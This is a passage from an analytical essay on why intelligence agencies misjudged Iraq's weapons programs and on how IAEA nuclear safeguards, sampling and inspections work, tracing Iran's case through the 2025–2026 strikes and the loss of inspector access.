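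The analysts' main evidence was satellite pictures of a distinctive tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons again, then that Iraq had already distributed these to its forces, and finally that it must have restarted production. The WMD Commission calls this "layering". If an analyst is 80 percent sure of each of three steps, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. The agencies stated the conclusion without carrying forward the doubts about each step.

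The apparent increase in truck traffic may not have been real either. Analysts began to see more of it in March 2002, the same month that American satellites began photographing suspect sites more often, but they didn't know how much the coverage had changed. Satellites had rarely photographed some of the depots before, so nobody knew how many trucks were normal there. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that activity at one of the most suspicious depots had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

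### Expecting deception

Analysts had good reason to expect Iraq to deceive them. They went wrong by using deception to explain away almost anything that contradicted their theory. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up temporarily to mislead them. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a "cover story". But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was almost no evidence either way.

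The clearest case is a CIA memorandum to a senior official about the mobile plants. It said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". UNSCOM was the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. If finding a mobile plant would have made the program more likely, then failing to find one had to make it less likely, at least slightly. The memorandum cited the failure as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding the plants and did not mention the possibility that there was nothing to hide.

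### Whether politics produced the error

The WMD Commission interviewed the analysts closely and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments. It blamed poor intelligence and poor analysis. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler had reported in July 2004 that it found no deliberate distortion, but it criticized weak checks on human sources and the loss of important warnings when the government turned secret assessments into a public dossier. It also concluded that the British claim that Iraq had sought African uranium was well founded, because Britain had intelligence besides the forged documents. ISG found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

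The Saltzman Institute's *Why Intelligence Fails* summarizes a book by Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, in which the error over Iraq is one of two cases. Jervis argued that the agencies' conclusion was a reasonable inference from Saddam's past and behavior, but that they stated it with far too much certainty. On this view, better methods would have made the estimate more tentative without reversing it. Many analysts told the commission that they did not see how they could have reached any other conclusion, which supports Jervis's view.

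Jervis's argument works better for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. By their own account, the CIA and DIA needed the aluminum tubes to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and a proper comparison with Iraq's rockets would have ruled the tubes out as evidence. The agreement of foreign intelligence services, often cited to show that the inference was reasonable, is also weaker support than it looks, because the services had been sharing reports without naming their sources and several may have relied on the same few people.

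Critics of this account put more weight on politics. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* describes a sharp change in official statements from mid-2002, with no new evidence in the public record to explain it. On August 26, weeks before the agencies wrote the estimate, Vice President Cheney said "we now know" that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. The excerpts from the classified estimate that the government released in July 2003 contained 40 caveats that officials had usually dropped in public. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, but the version published before the war omitted "we assess". The published version also mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes, when whole agencies did.

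*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a scholar's reply to Jervis, argues that intelligence failures free of political pressure cannot explain the invasion. The government had begun its public campaign for war before the estimate existed, and neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, read all of it at the time. This argument is strong as an account of the decision to invade but weaker as an explanation of the analysts' mistakes, which had begun earlier. Analysts raised their assessment of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, and were already arguing about the tubes in 2001.

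Politics may still have made the judgments harder to change in 2002. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding. Two CIA analysts who pushed for corrections after the invasion had to leave their unit. Analysts' denials of pressure are also fairly weak evidence, because people who had yielded to it would probably deny it too, perhaps sincerely. The commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

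Analysts were therefore mostly responsible for the underlying error, and politicians for the certainty with which it was presented to the public. How much the error mattered depends on why the United States went to war, which historians still dispute. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a "security school", which emphasizes fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and a "hegemony school", which emphasizes the wish to preserve and extend American dominance.

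### Why a disarmed Iraq could not prove it

Iraq had an obvious interest in showing that it had disarmed, but doing so was hard. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that from 1991 to 2003, each new admission confirmed that Iraq had lied before, which made other governments less willing to lift sanctions. Continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

The dilemma began with the way Iraq disarmed. In the spring of 1991 it concealed much of what it had. When inspections proved more intrusive than expected, Saddam had the undeclared weapons destroyed in secret that summer. Because no inspector witnessed this, Iraq could not easily prove later that the weapons were gone.

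Iraq declared, for example, that it had made 8,500 liters of anthrax. Inspectors calculated that it could have made about three times as much, and Iraq had proof of destroying only some of it. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors from 2000 to 2003, said of such unaccounted-for weapons, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." The American estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agent rested largely on similar gaps in Iraq's accounting and on its capacity to produce more.

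Jafar Dhia Jaffar, who had led the enrichment work, later recalled that "one cover-up led to another" (quoted from a history of the inspections in Milan 2020, *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*). In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation, but according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide. Saddam could not fully control his subordinates. ISG found two cases in which enrichment scientists, apparently on their own initiative, had kept documents and equipment because they expected the work to resume. If inspectors had discovered these, they would have had good reason to suspect that the leadership had ordered the scientists to keep them.

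Iraqi leaders also doubted that cooperation would be rewarded. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of coercion, compares Iraq's concessions with the credibility of the threats and promises it faced. It rates the threats as credible throughout, but not the promises. Iraq made concessions from 1991 to 1993 and in 1995, when the promise of relief was at least moderately credible, and refused in 1994 and from 1996 to 1998, when it was not. Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors in 2002 doesn't fit this pattern, because the promise was weak then too. The ratings are one scholar's judgments about a few episodes, so they only suggest a link between credible promises and concessions. Braut-Hegghammer finds that by the last months before the war, Iraqi leaders feared that new admissions would strengthen the case for invading.

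Because of the cheater's dilemma, analysts should have inferred less from Iraq's obstruction. Suppose they began with a 50 percent probability that Iraq had weapons, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them only 30 percent of the time, seeing obstruction raises the probability of weapons to 75 percent. If the cheater's dilemma would make a disarmed Iraq obstruct them 75 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 55 percent. American analysts did not seriously consider that Saddam might have disarmed and still be obstructing inspectors.

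### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

After a miss like the one in 1991, it is natural to require less proof before raising an alarm. The table shows the effect on a made-up set of 100 suspected programs, 20 of them real. With ordinary evidence, half of the real programs and 5 percent of the imaginary ones show strong signs. Another 30 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the imaginary ones show moderate signs. With better evidence, 80 percent of the real programs and 2.5 percent of the imaginary ones show strong signs.

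| Evidence | When analysts raise an alarm | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong signs only | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Moderate or strong signs | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | Always | 0 | 80 |
| Better | Strong signs only | 4 | 2 |

With the same evidence, analysts can cut the misses from ten to four only by accepting 16 more false alarms. Better evidence reduces both.

Accepting more false alarms can still be sensible. If M is the harm from missing a program and F is the harm from a false alarm, a government should act once the probability of a program exceeds F / (F + M). If missing a program is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 10 percent. Even when a weak suspicion justifies action, analysts should still describe it as weak.

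In 2002 the agencies blurred this distinction. Analysts expected American troops to face any weapons Iraq had, so they leaned toward the worst case without telling their readers. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center was more open in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which it labeled an aggressive attempt to find connections.

Analysts may also have personal reasons to prefer false alarms. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whose critique the Carnegie Endowment cites, traced a habit of gloomy estimates to the surprise attack on Israel in 1973. If a predicted disaster happens, the analyst is a hero, and if it doesn't, everyone is too relieved to complain. That was not true in 2003, when the false alarm over Iraq helped to justify a war.

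### Whether the remedies work

The WMD Commission wanted analysts to test alternative explanations routinely and wanted the agencies to set up teams to argue against the prevailing view. It offered little evidence that either practice makes judgments more accurate.

There is better evidence that national security officials are overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 officials of NATO members and partner countries. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time.

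Friedman also tested a brief remedy. A random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average error score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, a real but modest improvement. Answering "50 percent" to every question, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.250, better than either group. The officials were also giving quick answers to a survey, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

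Working analysts may need different advice. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Telling them to be less certain would have made their forecasts worse. Most agencies do not measure their own forecasting record, but they need to do so before deciding whether their analysts should be more or less confident.

Considering several hypotheses at once addresses a related bias. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that one statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false. Correcting this excess of about five points for each version of a question would not have been enough to overturn the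 2002 estimate. Considering several hypotheses would have helped more by making analysts look up the rocket.

The best-known formal method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. David Mandel, one of the researchers behind the Canadian study, and two colleagues tested it in a 2018 experiment. Intelligence analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than analysts who used no particular method. Correcting the analysts' answers so that they added up properly, and then averaging them, cut the error by more than half. The experiment used only one artificial task, but it gives reason to doubt that the method alone would have corrected the Iraq estimate.

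Outside review, which Jeremiah had recommended after India's tests, had a mixed record on Iraq. The IAEA's experts examined the evidence themselves, and the agency was right about both the tubes and the Niger documents. But the Army specialists whom the CIA relied on were also outsiders to the dispute, and their mistake made the CIA more confident. The majority kept its view even though the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both recorded dissents in the estimate.

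Some of the most useful reforms were clerical. For most CIA reports from human sources, analysts could not tell whether a series came from one person or several. The CIA began describing its sources more fully in September 2004, and DIA began making sure that it withdrew fabricated reports. These changes carry some risk, because more people learn details that could expose a source. But they improve the evidence, so they can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. A reader of the 2002 estimate who knew that about 100 reports came from one man, whom the Americans had not been allowed to question, could have doubted the mobile plants without any special training.

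## What inspectors can find, and what changed after Iraq

In early 2003, the IAEA's inspectors judged Iraq's aluminum tubes and the Niger documents more accurately than most intelligence agencies did. Twelve years earlier, the agency had missed a huge enrichment program in Iraq, even though its inspectors visited the country twice a year. By 2003, the UN Security Council had given inspectors extraordinary powers in Iraq. In most other countries, the agency has only its safeguards agreements, which work well for the nuclear material a state reports but, until the 1990s, did very little to detect unreported material or activities.

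### From declaration to discrepancy

Safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives it the design of each plant. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors walk through each plant with the drawings, because an extra pipe or door could be used to remove material.

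The plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, in which the amount at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the amount at the end. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, count the containers, and weigh some of them. They also measure the radiation from the containers, which indicates how enriched the uranium is, and send a few small samples to a laboratory for more exact analysis.

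Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it loses the record, inspectors have to take new measurements.

Inspectors return more often to material that a state could turn into a weapon more quickly. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. If the figures disagree, inspectors ask for an explanation and measure again. Many discrepancies are errors in paperwork or measurement. If the state cannot explain a serious discrepancy, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

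### Checking containers at random

Inspectors often check a random selection of containers instead of all of them. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A state that wanted one significant quantity, 25 kg, could empty five of them and refill them with something of the same weight. If inspectors check 37, they miss the theft only if all five are among the 63 they leave alone. The chance of that is

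(63 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.093.

They therefore have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one false container. A convenient approximation for the number to check is

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number the state has falsified, and β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept. With N = 100, D = 5 and β = 0.1, this gives 36.9.

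| Containers checked, out of 100 | Chance of detection if 5 are false | Chance of detection if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 37 | 91% | 37% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% |
| 90 | More than 99.9% | 90% |

Sampling is efficient here because the state has to falsify several containers to get enough for a bomb. If one container held a whole significant quantity, inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 for a 90 percent chance of catching the theft.

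A state could instead take a little from many containers. Removing a fifth of the uranium from 25 of them would also yield 25 kg. Inspectors would then need to check only eight containers to have a 91 percent chance of including one of the 25, but their instrument would have to be precise enough to detect that a fifth was missing. If the state took 5 percent from every container, any container they checked would be short, but only a very accurate measurement would reveal it. Inspectors therefore check many containers with quick instruments and a few with slow, accurate ones.

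None of this helps inspectors find a container that is not on the list. Suppose four out of five cheating states do so at an undeclared site. Checking 37 containers would then catch about 18 percent of the cheating states, and checking all 100 would catch only 20 percent. If inspectors initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that a state was cheating, a clean result from 37 containers should lower that only to about 17 percent.

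### Plants whose books never balance

Inspectors can account for sealed items by counting containers. But a reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, some of which sticks to pipes, and every measurement has some error. The recorded and measured amounts therefore never match exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the agency would have only about a 6 percent chance of detecting that 8 kg, one significant quantity, is missing. For a 95 percent chance at the same false-alarm rate, the standard error would have to fall to about 2.4 kg.

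Few plants are that large, and inspectors can draw up material balances more often, use cameras and install instruments inside the process. Even so, accounting alone cannot guard against diversion at every declared plant.

### Why negotiators left a gap

Governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members in 1970 and 1971. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets. The treaty did not require their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. The agency's 1957 statute had provided for access "at all times to all places", but the new agreement limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

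This was less careless than it now looks. Many experts expected a country that cheated to steal material from civilian plants, because building a secret enrichment plant seemed difficult. At the time, enrichment plants usually used gaseous diffusion, and it was reasonable to expect satellites or spies to find one. Satellites did later photograph Iraq's main plant, but the negotiators had wrongly assumed that somebody would recognize such a plant and tell the agency.

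The agreements did give the agency some authority to look further. They applied to all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state had reported it. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" if it found the state's information inadequate. Access required the state's consent, but the Board could declare it "essential and urgent", and a state that then refused would be defying the Board. Before 1991 the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site, partly because it did not accept the intelligence that might have shown where to look.

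In February 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, and the agency began accepting intelligence from governments. North Korea soon tested both changes. It had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and measured how much of one plutonium isotope had decayed into americium, which shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two nuclear waste sites, one of them disguised, where inspectors might have learned how much plutonium North Korea had made.

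In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. The inspectors had detected a false declaration, which they might well not have done before 1991. But they never learned how much plutonium was missing, and the threat of withdrawal made special inspections seem too dangerous to use often.

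### What the Additional Protocol added

The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, was meant to make it routine for inspectors to look beyond declared material. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare each extra declaration with satellite photographs and trade records, so a state hiding a program has to keep a larger set of false statements consistent.

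Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice, normally 24 hours, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. Under these rules, they could have asked to enter the building at Tuwaitha where Iraq was testing its separators. The protocol also lets inspectors request access elsewhere in the country to take environmental samples, but they need a reason to choose the place, and they would not have had one for Tarmiya. A state that cannot provide access has to try to satisfy the agency another way.

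The most useful new method was swipe sampling, which the agency had begun to use before the protocol allowed it in more places. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths, and laboratories then search the cloths for particles. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, but a laboratory can measure how enriched it is. Someone who wants to hide past work therefore has to remove almost every grain. However, inspectors cannot tell from an enriched particle alone who enriched the uranium, because it may have arrived on secondhand equipment.

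Baker found no known major failure of the system that combines the standard agreement with an Additional Protocol, while the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. This record is encouraging but incomplete, because a program that stayed secret would not appear in it. The protocol is also voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it or stop applying it. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never brought it into force.

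### Tips from outside and proof from inside

Inspectors still depend on others to tell them where to look. Baker describes a system in which intelligence agencies volunteer tips about suspected sites, the IAEA combines these with its own more limited information, and inspectors then investigate. Other governments may not trust the intelligence agencies, even though the agencies have satellites and informants. Inspectors cannot recruit spies, but they can enter a building with the state's consent and publish what they find.

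The case of Iran shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a small enrichment plant under construction and underground halls meant for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

The plant itself was probably not yet a violation. Under the reporting rule that then applied to Iran, known as Code 3.1, a state normally did not have to give the agency a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally spend years building one without telling anyone. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified version that requires notice as soon as the state decides to build.

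The inspectors' later work revealed clearer violations by Iran. Iran had secretly imported uranium in 1991 and used some of it to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It at first denied using nuclear material in its centrifuge research and would not let inspectors take samples at the workshop. Iran had renovated the building by the time it allowed sampling in August 2003, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted the tests that October.

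The particles also nearly led to a false alarm. Some contained highly enriched uranium, which might have meant that Iran was already making material for weapons. Iran said the particles had come from imported equipment, and the agency had no good way to check this without centrifuge parts from Pakistan. In 2005, after comparing the particles with those on the Pakistani parts, it found that most of the evidence supported Iran's explanation.

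Western intelligence agencies had watched Iran dig the second secret enrichment plant, Fordow, into a mountain near Qom for several years before it was made public. On September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that outsiders knew of the site, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another plant. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders publicly revealed it. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to be practical for fueling power reactors but enough for a weapons program. Iran claimed that it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007, but the IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule by itself.

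Inspectors had not discovered the plant, even though they were visiting Natanz regularly. They confirmed what it was and measured it, and Iran then operated it under safeguards. This was a partial success, because a secret plant is much less useful for a sneak-out once it is declared, but it depended almost entirely on foreign intelligence.

### The risks of depending on tips

A government that supplies a tip chooses which countries to report on and when. It has more reason to expose an enemy than a friend. It may also be mistaken, as the United States was about Iraq, or it may supply a forgery. Inspectors therefore cannot treat a tip as proof and need physical evidence from a different source.

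In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken Iran's archive of past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Some of the documents, together with other information, led inspectors to undeclared places in Iran. In February 2019 they took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had named in a speech five months earlier. Iran had cleared the site in the meantime, but the inspectors still found uranium particles produced by human activity. In 2020 Iran refused them access to two more places for several months. Once allowed in, they found such particles there as well.

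Israel had an obvious interest in accusing Iran, so its documents alone might have persuaded few countries other than its allies. The particles were much harder to dismiss. But Netanyahu's speech gave Iran months to clean up, and the cleanup may have destroyed better evidence.

In June 2025 the Board complained that Iran was "sanitizing locations" and had not given technically credible explanations for the particles, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) from FDD, a think tank that supports pressure on Iran. *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, from the Arms Control Association, which favors negotiation, also found the evidence of safeguards violations compelling, but noted that the agency linked some of the sites to work before 2003. The particles are therefore strong evidence that Iran hid nuclear material, but weaker evidence that it was building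 a weapon in 2025.

Relying on tips also makes it easier to accuse inspectors of taking sides. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts how Iran accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias after the strikes of June 2025. Iran would probably have accused him whatever the inspectors had done, but the agency is easier to attack when it uses Israeli documents.

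### Close monitoring and its decay

According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the IAEA investigated Iran's secret work from 2002 to 2015, paused, and opened a new investigation in 2019. The pause began with Iran's July 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and stop enriching at Fordow. In return, other countries lifted sanctions.

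Under the deal, the agency monitored the whole supply chain to make a secret plant harder to build. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again, and inspectors tracked uranium from the mines onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. This addressed the weakness in ordinary safeguards, because inspectors who know how many centrifuges a country has made can notice when some are missing, even if they don't know where they are. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would also have needed secret versions of several earlier steps, each of which might have exposed the program.

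This monitoring was cheap. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the protocol and checking Iran's commitments under the deal cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and saw Iran's stock of enriched uranium grow.

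The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium as of June 13, 2025. Most of it was enriched to below 5 percent, but 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 percent. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material under the NPT. The 440.9 kg contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes only around 1 percent of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent from natural uranium. A secret plant for this last step could therefore be much smaller than the centrifuge plants that satellites already struggle to find, so knowing where the 60 percent material is matters more than looking for the plant.

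### The strikes of June 2025 and after

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost two decades. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters. The United States joined the bombing on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

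Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for renewed inspections, but it ended that agreement in November, when the Board adopted another resolution against Iran. By late February 2026 inspectors had returned to all the undamaged facilities except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed sites.

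On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped. They resumed at the Bushehr nuclear power plant on June 1, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Russia, which has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran, insists on inspections there, but Bushehr is the least useful place to look for material Iran might turn into a bomb.

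That month, Grossi predicted that inspectors would get into the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran (Pandey 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), but they did not. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. FDD expects China and Russia to oppose any new penalties there. In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). By then the agency had lowered its immediate request to "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

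| What inspectors could check in Iran | 2016 to February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | Measured regularly | Measured regularly | Not measured since June 2025 |
| Known enrichment plants | Open to inspectors | Open to inspectors | Closed, with the location of one unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | Monitored | Closed | Closed |
| Undeclared places | Access under the Additional Protocol, sometimes after delays | No access under the protocol | No access under the protocol |

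Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and told the agency in February that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that Iran cannot make its obligations depend on the removal of threats. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, adds that the agency sees no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out.

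The agency is probably right about the law. But Iran has a plausible reason to refuse even if it is hiding no weapons work, because an inspection report would show its enemies which equipment and uranium had survived. The refusal is therefore only modest evidence of a secret program, as Coe and Vaynman's argument implies.

### Where the uranium is

Most of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is probably still at Isfahan. Grossi gave this as the agency's best estimate in April 2026, according to Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan* (2026). Satellite images from before the June 2025 war show a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there, and the agency believes the containers held this uranium. In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored such uranium. The images don't show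 whether the vehicles were moving uranium, repairing the tunnels or doing something else.

FDD writes that Iran is not believed to have recovered its uranium from the bombed sites, though whether the uranium survived is unknown. These judgments presumably rest on satellite imagery and other intelligence. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) explains that without inspectors, each government has to rely on its own estimates, and negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

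Renewed access would not settle the matter at once. Inspectors have a good starting figure, because they had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the strikes. About 42 kg of this uranium contains one significant quantity, roughly enough material for a weapon. If Iran eventually presented 399 kg and said that bombs had destroyed the rest, inspectors would have to search the rubble for traces of the missing 42 kg. The agency aims to detect such a loss within one month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check for nearly eighteen months.

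Centrifuges present a similar problem. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank founded by David Albright, estimated that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 of them, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Working out how many Iran has left also requires knowing how many it had made, and inspectors lost track of that in 2021.

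### Claims of new hidden sites

Iran is digging at several places that inspectors have not seen. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, in 2026 than in any earlier year. Iran no longer follows the modified Code 3.1, so it has not been giving the agency early designs for new facilities.

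In late November, Albright's institute pointed out another buried site near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work had begun there in December 2025. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) quotes researcher Sam Lair, who thinks the site could be a missile base, because its location and tunnel entrances resemble those of known bases, but considers it too early to tell.

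The location between two nuclear sites is weak evidence of enrichment, because Iran builds many tunnels for missiles and a country at war has reason to build more. The photographs would be strong evidence only if they showed something that a missile base would not have. An inspector could learn more in an afternoon by taking swipe samples, at least if nuclear material had already arrived.

### Whether the attacks drove the work out of sight

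Critics of the strikes argue that bombing inspected sites leads governments to work where inspectors cannot go. Iraq did this after the attack on its Osirak reactor. Iran told the agency that it had built Fordow as a backup because of growing threats to attack its other sites. The 2025 strikes also ended regular measurement of Iran's most dangerous nuclear material, and they began on the day inspectors were due at its newest plant.

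Supporters of the strikes reply that inspection had already failed. Inspectors had not counted centrifuges for four years, Iran had blocked questions about undeclared sites since 2019, and the Board had just found that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran had also built Natanz in secret before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. FDD claims that the attacks prevented Iran from getting nuclear weapons and destroyed much of its capacity to make them.

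The supporters are right that inspectors could not rule out a secret plant in June 2025. But inspectors had measured nearly all of the 60 percent uranium that a small secret plant would have needed to make a bomb quickly, and they had publicly reported how fast the stockpile was growing. Inspections did not stop that growth because inspectors have no power to seize uranium and governments could not agree on what to do about it. FDD's claim that the attacks prevented a bomb also assumes that Iran had decided to build one, but US intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that it had not.

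Whether the attacks made the world safer is a separate question from whether they made Iran easier to watch. Suppose, for illustration, that they cut the chance of Iran building a bomb within a few years from 50 percent to 20 percent, but raised the chance that outsiders would miss such a bomb from 10 percent to 60 percent. The chance of a bomb would fall by more than half, but the chance of an undetected bomb would rise from 5 percent to 12 percent.

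The real numbers are unknown, and the first pair depends on how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived. On detection alone, the evidence points fairly clearly to a decline. It began when the 2015 deal collapsed, but in June 2025 outsiders still knew almost exactly how much 60 percent uranium Iran had, and now they don't know even roughly. A new agreement could restore some of this knowledge. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that agreements without the agency's verification "do not stand up to scrutiny", according to the IAEA (2026). Iran would have to believe that opening its tunnels would not lead to more bombing, which will be hard to promise credibly after two rounds of attacks in nine months.

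## How hidden programs came to light, and how often they were missed

An exile group and foreign intelligence agencies exposed Iran's secret enrichment plants, and inspectors then confirmed what Iran was doing there. Other hidden programs have come to light through a test, a defector, a seized cargo or a government's confession, and some had already produced weapons by then.

### The Soviet Union and South Africa

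The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence agencies had thought the most likely date was 1953, according to *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014). Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build one. As late as July 1, 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviets could not build a bomb before mid-1951, according to *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues).

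In May and June 1945, Groves had tried to check his estimate with executives of the companies that had built the American plants. One from DuPont described Soviet workers in Moscow who let machinery wreck itself, and one from Union Carbide thought a gaseous diffusion plant would take at least ten years. But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought the Soviets would need "at least four or five years" to build a plutonium plant, assuming they had the basic plans. That meant 1949 or 1950 at the earliest, and Soviet spies did supply information about the American project. According to Houghton, Groves still grew more confident in his estimate with each witness.

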